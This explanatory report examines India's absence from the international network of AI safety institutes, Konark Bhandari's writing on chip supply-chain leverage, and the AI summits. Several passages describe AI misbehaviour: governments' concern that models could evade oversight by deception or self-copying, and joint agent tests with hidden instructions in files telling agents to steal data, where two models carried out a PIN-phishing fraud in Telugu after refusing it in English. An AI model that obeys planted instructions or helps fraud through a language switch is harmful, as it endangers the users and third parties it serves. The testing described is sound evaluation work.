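# Konark Bhandari, India and the international network of AI safety institutes

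## Who is Konark Bhandari, and what are the AI summits and the network of safety institutes?

Konark Bhandari is a lawyer and a fellow at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He writes mainly about semiconductors, export controls (government limits on selling or transferring sensitive technology abroad) and technology partnerships between states. His field is related to the wider question of which international arrangements around advanced AI India should belong to. One of these is a network of public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Ten members, not including India, launched the network in November 2024. India has since announced its own safety institute and, in February 2026, hosted the latest of the AI summits that led to the network.

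Bhandari worked in competition law before he began writing about chips. He holds law degrees from Pune and Singapore, spent several years at the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia in Singapore, and worked at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, where he briefed the chairperson's office on ongoing cases and wrote speeches. His Carnegie Endowment profile, *Konark Bhandari*, also lists a fellowship at the Centre for the Digital Future, where he compared how different countries regulate technology platforms. At Carnegie India he has written about India's and China's semiconductor programmes, space regulation, and a possible successor to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls. His Council on Foreign Relations profile, also titled *Konark Bhandari*, lists technology transfer among his subjects too. His contribution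 to the summit debate is an essay on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026). In it he favours bargaining power in the supply chain over an all-out drive for self-sufficiency. His colleagues Nidhi Singh and Tejas Bharadwaj wrote the collection's essays on the summit process and AI safety.

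### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate. Its staff test whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They often do this before the model's release and by agreement with its developer. They also work on the testing methods, which are still new.

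Britain set up the first AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Until then, companies had only briefed officials on what their models might do (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). At Bletchley, the companies present agreed to independent testing. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU later set up their own bodies.

These bodies have very unequal powers. The British institute cannot block a model or fine its maker, and it depends on companies' consent for access. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed centralising more oversight in the office.

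Britain also renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the federal standards agency. Bharadwaj says the institutes now test for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, whereas they once also covered bias and freedom of speech. This looks more like a change of focus than the broadening of scope he calls it.

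### Bletchley and Seoul

The AI summit series has had four intergovernmental meetings so far: Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including India, China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on frontier AI. New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promises to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientific research on frontier AI safety.

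A smaller group went further on the summit's last day. The chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covers the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It does not mention India. Bharadwaj writes that countries and companies at Bletchley agreed to state-led testing of new models before deployment. Among governments, only this smaller group agreed to that.

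The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later, on 21 May 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its annex is the network's founding document. In the texts, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders said they would share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, and exchange or jointly build evaluations. They also stated an ambition to develop "an international network among key partners". Sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the same summit.

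On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries, including India, and a representative of the EU agreed a separate Seoul statement that is longer than the leaders' declaration and in places blunter. They recognised that a model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They also affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes, planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets through them, and noted the need for test methods that take account of different languages and cultures. By listing India among the notable omissions at Seoul without mentioning the ministers' statement, Bharadwaj makes India look further from the safety agenda than it was. It is unclear from the texts whether India declined to join the leaders' declaration or the hosts never offered it the chance.

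### The network, then and now

The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its first members, according to the mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), were bodies from:

- Australia
- Canada
- the European Commission
- France
- Japan
- Kenya
- South Korea
- Singapore
- the United Kingdom
- the United States

The United States was the network's first chair. In *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), ANSI, the American standards body, wrote that the network would first work on the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers use to build many applications) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

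Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, have no seat of their own, though the EU has one. Kenya, the newcomer, had endorsed the same two texts as India, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, and had no part in either leaders' document, but it still became a founding member. So India's absence from the leaders' declaration cannot by itself explain its absence from the network. A founding member also did not need an institute like Britain's, since the mission statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. India had no institute of any kind in November 2024, which may be part of the reason it is not a member.

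A year later, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gives the group's purpose as shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

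The group's work has also become more technical. In 2026 it met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference and completed its first best-practice guidance, written for outside evaluators. The British institute's account of the meeting, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describes guidance on how to define a test's purpose and choose benchmarks to match, keep results comparable between evaluators, draw out the full ability of a model that may underperform on a first attempt, and keep logs. Individual members published notes alongside it. In its note, the French institute advises evaluators with little money or compute to identify first which decision a test will inform and to begin with light tests. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

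AISI's account lists the same ten members as at the launch. India is not among them, and neither the San Diego announcement nor the Seoul account mentions observers. On the public record, India is neither a member nor an observer as of December 2026, though informal contact between officials might not appear there.

### Paris and New Delhi

India's part in the summits grew while it stayed outside the network. It co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement on the day, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). The statement dealt largely with access to AI, market concentration and sustainability. The summit also produced an observatory of AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency. Britain and the United States, the two governments that have led the network in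 turn, refused to sign. The British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. The American vice-president criticised European regulation in his speech and called for talk of opportunity.

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series to take place in the Global South. It was also by far the largest, with some 600,000 attendees and delegations from more than 100 countries by Singh's account. India focused it on using AI in farming, health care, schools and public services. The summit produced a declaration, a charter on wider access to AI resources, and a repository of AI projects that other countries could copy. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented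 languages.

China, Russia, the whole G7 and every member of the network endorsed the Delhi Declaration. Bharadwaj fairly credits India's diplomacy with balancing divergent approaches to AI, but the declaration required very little of its signatories, and a government could sign it without changing its position on testing models. The copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives. The United States said at the same summit that it strongly disagreed with any global mechanism for governing AI.

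The word "safety" does not occur in the declaration. One of the summit's seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of tools for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The declaration includes a Trusted AI Commons, which appears to be the same project. Bharadwaj takes the proposal as a sign that India remained committed to the safety discussion even though it did not press for the word.

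He also counts references to "AI safety" in the four main declarations and gets 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in Delhi. These figures actually match the number of words that begin with "safe", including "safeguards", though the Seoul figure matches only if the declaration's title is counted. The phrase "AI safety" itself is less common and appears most often in the Seoul declaration.

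| Summit | Governments behind the main text | India | Words beginning with "safe" | Phrase "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | 15 | 4 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders) | Signed only the ministers' statement | 14 | 7 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Co-chaired and signed | 6 | 2 |
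| New Delhi, February 2026 | At least 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Hosted and signed | 0 | 0 |

By either count, the word appears less often after Seoul and then disappears, so Bharadwaj's main point still holds after the correction. Some of his signatory numbers also need correcting. He gives nine countries for Seoul, but his table names ten; the list in his main text omits South Korea, the co-host. For Paris, he gives 57 in one place and 58 in another.

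The number of endorsements for the Delhi declaration is harder to establish. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, put the total at 88 countries and organisations the day after the summit closed. The embassy's copy lists 89 names, two of them organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian public information portal, has 91. Singh gives more than 92 countries and organisations combined, and Bharadwaj gives 92 countries plus two organisations. Late endorsements probably explain most of the differences, and Bharadwaj may have counted the two organisations twice.

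Switzerland hosts the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### India's own institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, ten weeks after the network's launch in San Francisco and less than a fortnight before the Paris summit. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that also pays for shared compute and datasets. It uses a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office coordinates and universities and other partner institutions do the technical work. Britain instead hired researchers into a single organisation. India's model draws on existing engineering schools and costs less to start, but it may leave the country without one team that has the staff, compute and established relationships with developers to examine a frontier model before release.

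The institute has produced little public work since then, and no widely known evaluation of a frontier model. The government looks to it for technical expertise in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, and the commons from the Delhi summit is close to its remit.

By the autumn of 2026, people were arguing publicly about the gap. *AI agents raise safety concerns* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that recent incidents involving AI agents had revived the debate over binding oversight and independent testing in India. A week later, an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) warned that otherwise "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". India had announced such an institute twenty months earlier, but the headline suggests that at least some Indian observers do not think its hub and spokes amount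 to one yet.

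## What has Bhandari argued about India's place in AI?

Bhandari does not appear to have said anything in public about the international network of AI safety institutes, and his work gives no basis for guessing whether he thinks India should join it. He mentioned safety institutes in passing in *Build, Not Buy* (31 July 2026), where he wrote that India has not yet built the institutes, testing frameworks and secure corporate systems that "might have earned early access" to the most powerful AI models. Otherwise he writes about AI mainly as a question of hardware, asking which parts of the supply chain India could own and what it could bargain for in return.

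Bhandari also discussed chips in an interview with the ANI news agency at a Carnegie technology conference in December 2025, two months before the Delhi summit. The Tribune published his remarks in *India accelerating semiconductor ambitions, entering decisive new phase* (2025). His Carnegie Endowment profile lists an episode he hosted of the podcast *Interpreting India*, which was closer to international AI governance. He and his guest, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, discussed military uses of AI and the UN's role in governing them, though her views there are not evidence of his.

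### Early access to Mythos

The remark about institutes concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model's hacking abilities were so strong that the company gave it to only about forty organisations. By Bhandari's account, thirty-nine of these were American and the other was the British safety institute. India had no access. Its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge from Mythos "unprecedented", and the government opened talks with Anthropic to get access, according to ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI*. Bhandari calls the episode a wake-up call for people who had assumed that India's large market would make it among the first to get access.

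Britain is good evidence for his view that testing capacity can earn access, since its well-staffed institute already worked with the developers. But on the same figures, none of the network's members apart from Britain and the United States had access either, though Japan, Singapore and Canada all have institutes. Having an institute in the network was therefore not enough, and Britain's close security ties with Washington may have counted for as much as its testers.

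He also leaves out the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had announced eighteen months earlier, as IndiaAI reported in *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The institute's thin public record supports Bhandari if he means that India has no institute able to examine a model like Mythos, but he is wrong if he means that India has not even announced one.

Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that by July the IT ministry was using other frontier models to look for weaknesses in critical software and was speeding up work on Indian models. The software testing gives India some of the practical testing experience that Bhandari finds lacking, though testing software with a model is a different skill from testing the model itself.

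### The April 2026 essay

Bhandari's fullest statement on AI is "India's AI Compute Question", his essay in the April collection by Singh and colleagues. He opens by warning that countries such as India may suffer AI's harms while getting few of its benefits, and may lack frontier AI when their adversaries have it.

He credits this view to other Carnegie scholars. The endnotes in Singh and colleagues cite a blog post by Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, as its source. The post, *What AI Summits Are For*, summarises an essay that Leicht wrote with Sam Winter-Levy for *Foreign Affairs* about "middle powers", countries that do not develop frontier AI but have enough economic or strategic weight to matter beyond their borders. Bhandari applies to India Leicht and Winter-Levy's argument that such countries will struggle to get frontier AI for themselves, while their rivals will find it much easier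 to use frontier AI against them.

In December 2025 the office of India's principal scientific adviser published a white paper on sharing AI infrastructure. The office recommended treating compute, datasets and models as digital public goods, starting with common standards and access rules and moving on to a coordinated exchange of computing capacity. Bhandari thinks this is a thoughtful plan for a domestic problem. It might give an Indian start-up cheaper time on chips, but it has no bearing on whether India can keep buying them, which he calls a "related but distinct" problem.

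His answer to the second problem is to find a bottleneck, a point in the supply chain that others depend on, and to build industrial and foreign policy around it. The phrase "leveraging bottlenecks" comes from the subtitle of a post listed on Leicht's blog *Threading the Needle*. But Leicht and Winter-Levy treat access and bottlenecks separately. In their account, a middle power can seek access to frontier AI by siding with one great power, by playing both sides, or by a "sovereignty moonshot", an all-out attempt to build its own. A place in the supply chain serves a different purpose, which is to keep an economic stake in AI's progress. Bhandari expects a bottleneck to secure both access to AI and a lasting negotiating position, but his essay does not supply the extra argument this requires.

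Leicht has also argued for something much closer to a moonshot. In a podcast episode that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposes that allied democracies build frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. India's AI mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or roughly $1.25 billion. That gap makes Bhandari's caution about moonshots easy to understand, at least for India on its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every layer of AI and should not aim at self-sufficiency.

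Bhandari says India has to know what the world needs and what India can make before it can choose a bottleneck. He models his proposal on an emergency order that the petroleum ministry issued when the conflict between the United States and Iran disrupted gas supplies. The order required every company in the oil and gas chain to report its production, imports, stocks and consumption in detail. With similar data on chips, circuit boards, server racks, cooling systems and transformers, officials could see shortages coming and judge where new data centres were viable. The proposal is sensible and cheap. But the data would mainly cover Indian supply and demand, and officials would also need to know about foreign factories to find a bottleneck that foreigners depend on.

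### Can packaging be a bottleneck?

The essay's main example is the packaging and testing of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. After a factory makes chips on a silicon wafer, workers at another plant cut the wafer up, mount and connect each chip so it can go on a circuit board, and check that it works. Many chip companies pay contractors to do this.

Most AI computing runs on GPUs, which are much better suited to it than CPUs, but the two work alongside each other. Bhandari cites market analysts who see data centres using CPUs more heavily for both training and inference (running a trained model). Intel reported stronger demand for data-centre CPUs in late 2025. Making and packaging CPUs is also easier than making the most advanced GPUs. India has new packaging plants on the way, including Micron's in Gujarat and Tata's in Assam, both of which he described in July as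 close to commercial production. If the demand lasts, India would have suitable plants in time to help meet it.

He also suggests a route through Apple. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 48 percent in 2025, while smartphone revenue rose 11 percent. AI companies are therefore becoming more important to TSMC relative to phone makers, but Apple still matters to it because Apple's products draw on more than a dozen TSMC factories. India already assembles iPhones, and Bhandari asks whether it could move up to supplying Apple's wider range of chips.

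He supports this with a figure of $50 billion for Apple's exports from India. According to the headline of the news report he cites, India had shipped iPhones worth that much "till December 2025", so the figure looks like a total over several years, not an annual one. More importantly, Apple's chips go mostly into phones and computers, so packaging them would be good business for India but would not make an AI developer in California depend on it.

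A bottleneck gives a country power only if its customers cannot go elsewhere. Bhandari recommends CPU packaging partly because it is easier than the alternatives, but it is easier for other countries too. Taiwan, China and Malaysia have had large packaging industries for decades. If India threatened to withhold packaged CPUs, it would probably lose the orders. India would instead have the milder influence of a useful supplier. Companies that had invested in Indian plants would lobby for good relations, and buyers worried about depending on Taiwan would value a second source.

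In July he proposed a stronger candidate, advanced packaging. AI chips need a lot of memory very close to the processor, so manufacturers now stack and join several small chips in one unit. He suggests that India make interposers, the thin layers that connect the chips. These can use 65-nanometre production, an old process that India could set up without the most advanced machines. He also suggests work on cooling, since stacked chips get very hot. He says most American export controls apply to other parts of the supply chain, which leaves India freer to enter this one. This proposal is more specific than the April essay and closer to what AI companies lack. But NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, is aiming only for a "top-three global position" in advanced packaging. Even if India achieved that, buyers would have at least two other countries to choose from.

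Bhandari's best example of a true bottleneck is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In the 1990s it was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon. It worked with Zeiss on lenses, formed a European research consortium in 1998 to study extreme ultraviolet light, and later won backing from Intel, which did not want to depend on one supplier. Bhandari wants India to look for a hard problem that others have given up on and solve it with partners, not necessarily to become another ASML.

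Chipmakers began mass production with the machines about twenty years after that consortium. Such a long wait is a problem if, as he warns at the end of his April essay, India's negotiating terms "may worsen as frontier AI gets bigger" and it may do far better by acting early than by bargaining later from weakness. He does not explain why the terms would worsen. The likely reasons are that the best models become more valuable, few companies can afford to make them, and governments start to guard them as security assets. The Mythos case gives some support to all three. If he is right, India has little time. The work it can do soon, such as ordinary packaging, gives it little leverage, and technology that would give it a lot could take decades. Advanced packaging is a reasonable compromise, but neither article addresses this problem directly.

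He considers the possibility that the AI boom ends. American companies spent $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and he lists unsold stock, slow construction, and shortages of energy and water among the risks for any country that bets on the hardware. He concludes that India should choose its part of the infrastructure carefully rather than stay out. CPU packaging is a fairly safe choice because ordinary servers need CPUs too. But a downturn would reduce India's revenue and also weaken the leverage that was the reason for building the plants, since suppliers have the most bargaining power when capacity is scarce.

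### Export controls and technology clubs

Bhandari was writing about access to foreign technology well before the Delhi summit. *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (2023) compares export controls with the tariffs of the US–China trade war. Tariffs on Chinese goods helped third countries such as Vietnam because buyers could move their orders there. Controls on advanced chips do not give third countries the same opportunity, since buyers usually cannot find a substitute at any price. This distinction is also the best test of his later proposals. By his reasoning, a packaging plant that customers can replace is in the same position as the Chinese goods under tariffs, because buyers can take their orders elsewhere.

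The United States had aimed its 2022 export controls at China, but the rules that Japan and the Netherlands then adopted named no country. Bhandari pointed out that Japanese and Dutch officials could therefore refuse exports to India as well. Because India's access to technology depended partly on its partners' trust, he advised it to make sure that nobody used it to smuggle chips to Russia or other sanctioned buyers. He also advised it to press its case through the Strategic Trade Dialogue, which it had set up with the United States that year.

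A few months later, in *COCOM 2.0* (2024), he explored how a new export-control regime modelled on the Cold War committee could help American allies and technology companies find common ground on US export rules. He has also contributed to a "readiness assessment" of India's chip industry by the American and Indian semiconductor associations, which was part of a wider technology initiative between the two governments.

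By July 2026 Bhandari had a more direct example of what a country can lose by being outside a favoured group. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many AI chips most countries could import, but exempted eighteen. India was not exempt and would have needed government-to-government assurances to qualify for higher limits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but Bhandari notes that the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, later decided that the rescission must go to Congress before it takes effect. A future administration might also bring the limits back.

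### Pax Silica

The clearest case of India being left out and later joining is Pax Silica, a US-led group on the supply chains for AI and chips. The US launched it in December 2025 with eight partners: Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Australia, Britain, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Five of these also belong to the network of safety institutes. India was not included, and some commentators feared it had missed the chance to help shape the supply chains. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited, and it signed on the last day of the Delhi summit in February.

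The timing made sense to Bhandari because he considers Pax Silica more an AI agreement than a chip agreement. In *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), he counts seven uses of "artificial intelligence" and one use of "semiconductors" in its declaration. He sees the agreement as a way for Washington to spread American AI technology and keep Chinese technology out. For India, it was a great improvement on the Diffusion Rule because the declaration offers trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology and so far requires no licence.

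He welcomed India's entry but advised his readers to "hold our applause" until the details were clear. India had little to offer in most of the hardware that Washington wants to promote, and its subsidised computing service runs on Nvidia and Google chips. It did have some strengths in data-centre equipment, where Indian firms are among the ten largest suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear. He also expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and wanted Washington to promise not to withdraw technology arbitrarily once India had adopted it. In April he called the signing "a good start".

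Bhandari puts more weight on acting early than a former Indian ambassador to the UN did in NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, written before India joined. The ambassador argued that members write the rules and get protection first in a crisis, while outsiders face delays, paperwork and higher prices. But he did not think India should hurry, since it had joined the Minerals Security Partnership, another US-led group, a year after its launch, and could enter Pax Silica on better terms once it had more to offer. Both men want India to build capacity above all.

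India was outside Pax Silica for about two months, and there is no sign that it lost much. The members had agreed on few rules by then. When India joined, the Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) found that the group had made many announcements but produced little workable policy. Business Standard's *The import factor* reported that Indian delegates attended the group's second summit in Washington in June. A longer absence, or absence from a group with binding rules, could have done India more harm.

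Membership may also have drawbacks. Rami Niranjan Desai of the India Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, warns of "embedded asymmetries" in a US-anchored system in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*. Bhandari's request for assurances suggests that he shares some of this concern.

### Would leverage in hardware bring access to models?

Those assurances were tested within months, when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new Fable 5 model. The company said it had to disable two models altogether, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. India had been a member of Pax Silica for nearly four months, and Japan and South Korea for longer, but the order made no exception for them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About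 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. Bhandari, writing at the end of July, uses the case to show that American controls have become unpredictable but does not mention that the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

The Netherlands is an even harder case for his theory. ASML gives it about as strong a bottleneck as any country could have, yet no Dutch organisation was among the forty with early access to Mythos. Britain, which has nothing comparable in chipmaking, was the only foreign country on the list. This is one model at one time, and the Dutch may never have tried to bargain for access. Still, it suggests a government that wants early access to a powerful model would do better to hire people who can test it than to build a chip packaging plant.

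Making hardware does seem to help a country get access to other hardware. According to Bhandari, the eighteen countries exempt from the Diffusion Rule's limits were members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, close NATO allies or major semiconductor hubs. A larger chip industry might therefore protect India's supply of GPUs if those limits returned, and with enough GPUs India could at least train and run its own models.

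The link is even weaker for safety testing. Kenya, for example, is a founding member of the network but has no important place in the chip supply chain. Bhandari also treats the ability to evaluate frontier AI as a separate task. In July he listed it among the "known unknowns", things that India knows it lacks and has begun to work on. He thinks the greatest strategic advantage lies in some component or process that the leading AI powers will need and nobody in India has yet thought of making.

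## Should India work with the network, and what does it lose outside?

Several of Bhandari's colleagues at Carnegie India have written about whether India should work with the network, a question he does not address. The first two essays appeared in 2024, after governments had agreed at Seoul to link their safety institutes but before the network had met. They therefore focus on whether India should have an institute, and treat joining the others as a step that would follow.

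### The debate in 2024

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, made the case for an Indian institute a month after the Seoul summit. An institute would give the government technical staff who could test AI models. It would also help Indian companies abroad, because a product tested in one country can more easily meet another's requirements when their institutes use compatible methods. And it would keep India in the international talks on safety, including the coming summit in France. They asked the government to convene a discussion on whether India needs an institute, but did not go as far as telling it to found one.

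The argument about a voice in the talks has held up least well. India co-chaired the Paris summit when its institute was less than two weeks old, and hosted the next summit when the institute had published very little. The argument about expertise looks stronger since the Mythos episode.

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, found two camps in India after talking to people in industry, government and civil society. One camp thought that an AI safety institute on India's own terms would help global cooperation, encourage other developing countries to follow, and stop rich countries from dominating the norms. The other suspected that it would be another regulator in a field where many ministries were already involved, and asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

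Chaudhuri attributed much of the doubt to a belief that safety institutes were rule-making bodies. That belief was mostly wrong, since few of the institutes could regulate anyone. The sceptics had a better point when they asked what purpose a new body would serve.

Bhandari himself proposed something that "does not even need to be called an institute". A leading technology university or an incubator would house it and connect it to other groups around the country. It would offer cheap compute and labs to people working on farming, water or health, so that technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work beside Germans and Americans. Ministries would continue to regulate. The plan is attractive for a development lab, but it would not obviously produce anyone able to check whether a frontier model can break into a power grid. He was cautious about the network. Some experts expected it to set global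 standards and others only looser norms, and he thought it would influence the world's approach to AI safety either way.

In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Jameela Sahiba (2024) of The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank, assumed that India would take part. The paper described the future institute as part of the global network and as a bridge between developed and developing countries. The network launched a month later without India.

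### What the members do together

The members meet, write guidance and run joint tests, in which several institutes put the same AI models through agreed tests and compare the results. They have published three of these joint tests.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages | Institutes need to align their methods before they can compare results |
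| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking ability (Mistral Large only) | Human reviewers find errors that automated graders miss |
| Third, full report 2026 | Six unnamed models, two of them used only as graders | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking ability | Agents behave less safely than chatbots, and AI graders cannot yet replace people |

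The first exercise was a pilot led by the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. The second was much larger. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members produced 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts, another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. The automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

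The third exercise tested agents rather than chatbots. In the part Singapore led, each agent received 156 tasks in each language and simulated tools for actions such as reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the text the user wanted to post included a password. Two AI models and human annotators then judged the full record of each agent's actions.

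In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. The best scores in the previous exercise were about 99 percent, although the models and tasks were different. A model could pass by refusing to help a criminal or by completing a harmless task safely, so a low score could reflect dangerous behaviour, incompetence or both. The team ran each test only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

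Britain led the hacking tests, which taught the institutes mostly about method. The United States is not listed as a participant. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the institutes varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do. Anyone can read these lessons in the published report, but the institutes that took part also have staff with experience of running the tests.

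### Testing Hindi and Telugu without India

The second and third exercises both included Telugu, a language of southern India, and the third also included Hindi. No Indian institute took part. Canada's institute wrote the Telugu chapter of the third report, and Singapore's wrote the Hindi chapter.

Both teams had to make many small decisions about Indian life. In tasks that Kenya had contributed, the Singaporeans replaced the phone company Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money. They also changed some mentions of international bank account numbers to UPI, India's instant payment system, and kept English words that Hindi speakers normally use. The Canadians started with Google Translate, then had one annotator edit the Telugu and another review it. These choices were sensible, but if India had been in the network, its own institute could have made them.

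In Hindi, the two models passed 48 and 26 percent of the tasks, and their combined pass rate was only about three points lower than in English. In Telugu, the larger model's pass rate was about 25 points below its English level and the smaller one's about 10 points below, and the smaller model answered in English roughly half the time. One task asked the agent to pose as a Safaricom employee and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Both models refused the task in English but carried it out in Telugu. The Canadian team concluded that people could use the language to get around an agent's safeguards.

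Part of the gap came from technical failures. On the privacy tasks, these affected the larger model in about 14 percent of cases in Telugu and 1.3 percent in English. The Canadians also tried a small filter model that screens prompts before they reach the agent. It flagged 99 percent of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5 percent of the privacy prompts as harmful, which they found promising. But most of the privacy prompts came from users with harmless aims, so the filter may flag nearly every prompt.

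India paid nothing for this work and can use the results as freely as any member, but it had no say in which languages, crimes and products to test. The exercise covered two of India's 22 official languages, Hindi and Telugu. The public report calls the models only A and B, so an Indian official who reads it learns that two models will help a fraudster in Telugu but not which two. The institutes that ran the tests presumably know. Kenya, which has far fewer engineers than India, wrote ten of the fraud tasks itself, and its Safaricom task was the one that exposed the problem in Telugu.

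### Could the network's standards come to bind Indian firms?

The main argument against staying outside is that India may have to follow rules it did not help write. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, made a version of this argument in New Delhi in February 2026, when he called the exclusion of most of the world from the institutes' network unacceptable (Digital Watch transcript, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). He said that benchmarks are not neutral, and that a handful of institutions should not decide which risks to measure and what counts as safe. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) also makes the case for including countries like India. It warns against assuming that they will never build highly capable AI, and adds that leaving them out would anger many people in rich countries too.

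*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes the worry more specific by matching types of standard to groups of countries. It assigns product testing, measurement and safety thresholds to the signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration, because these depend on shared values and a similar appetite for risk. It favours worldwide participation for interface and networking standards. Under that division, India would have no say in how safe AI systems must be, though it would help decide how they connect.

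A standard of this kind would bind an Indian company only if the institutes agreed on a method, formal standards bodies or regulators in member countries adopted it, and customers there then refused products that had not passed. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, support the early steps. They note that the network does not set standards but say that agreement within it could contribute to the work of bodies that do.

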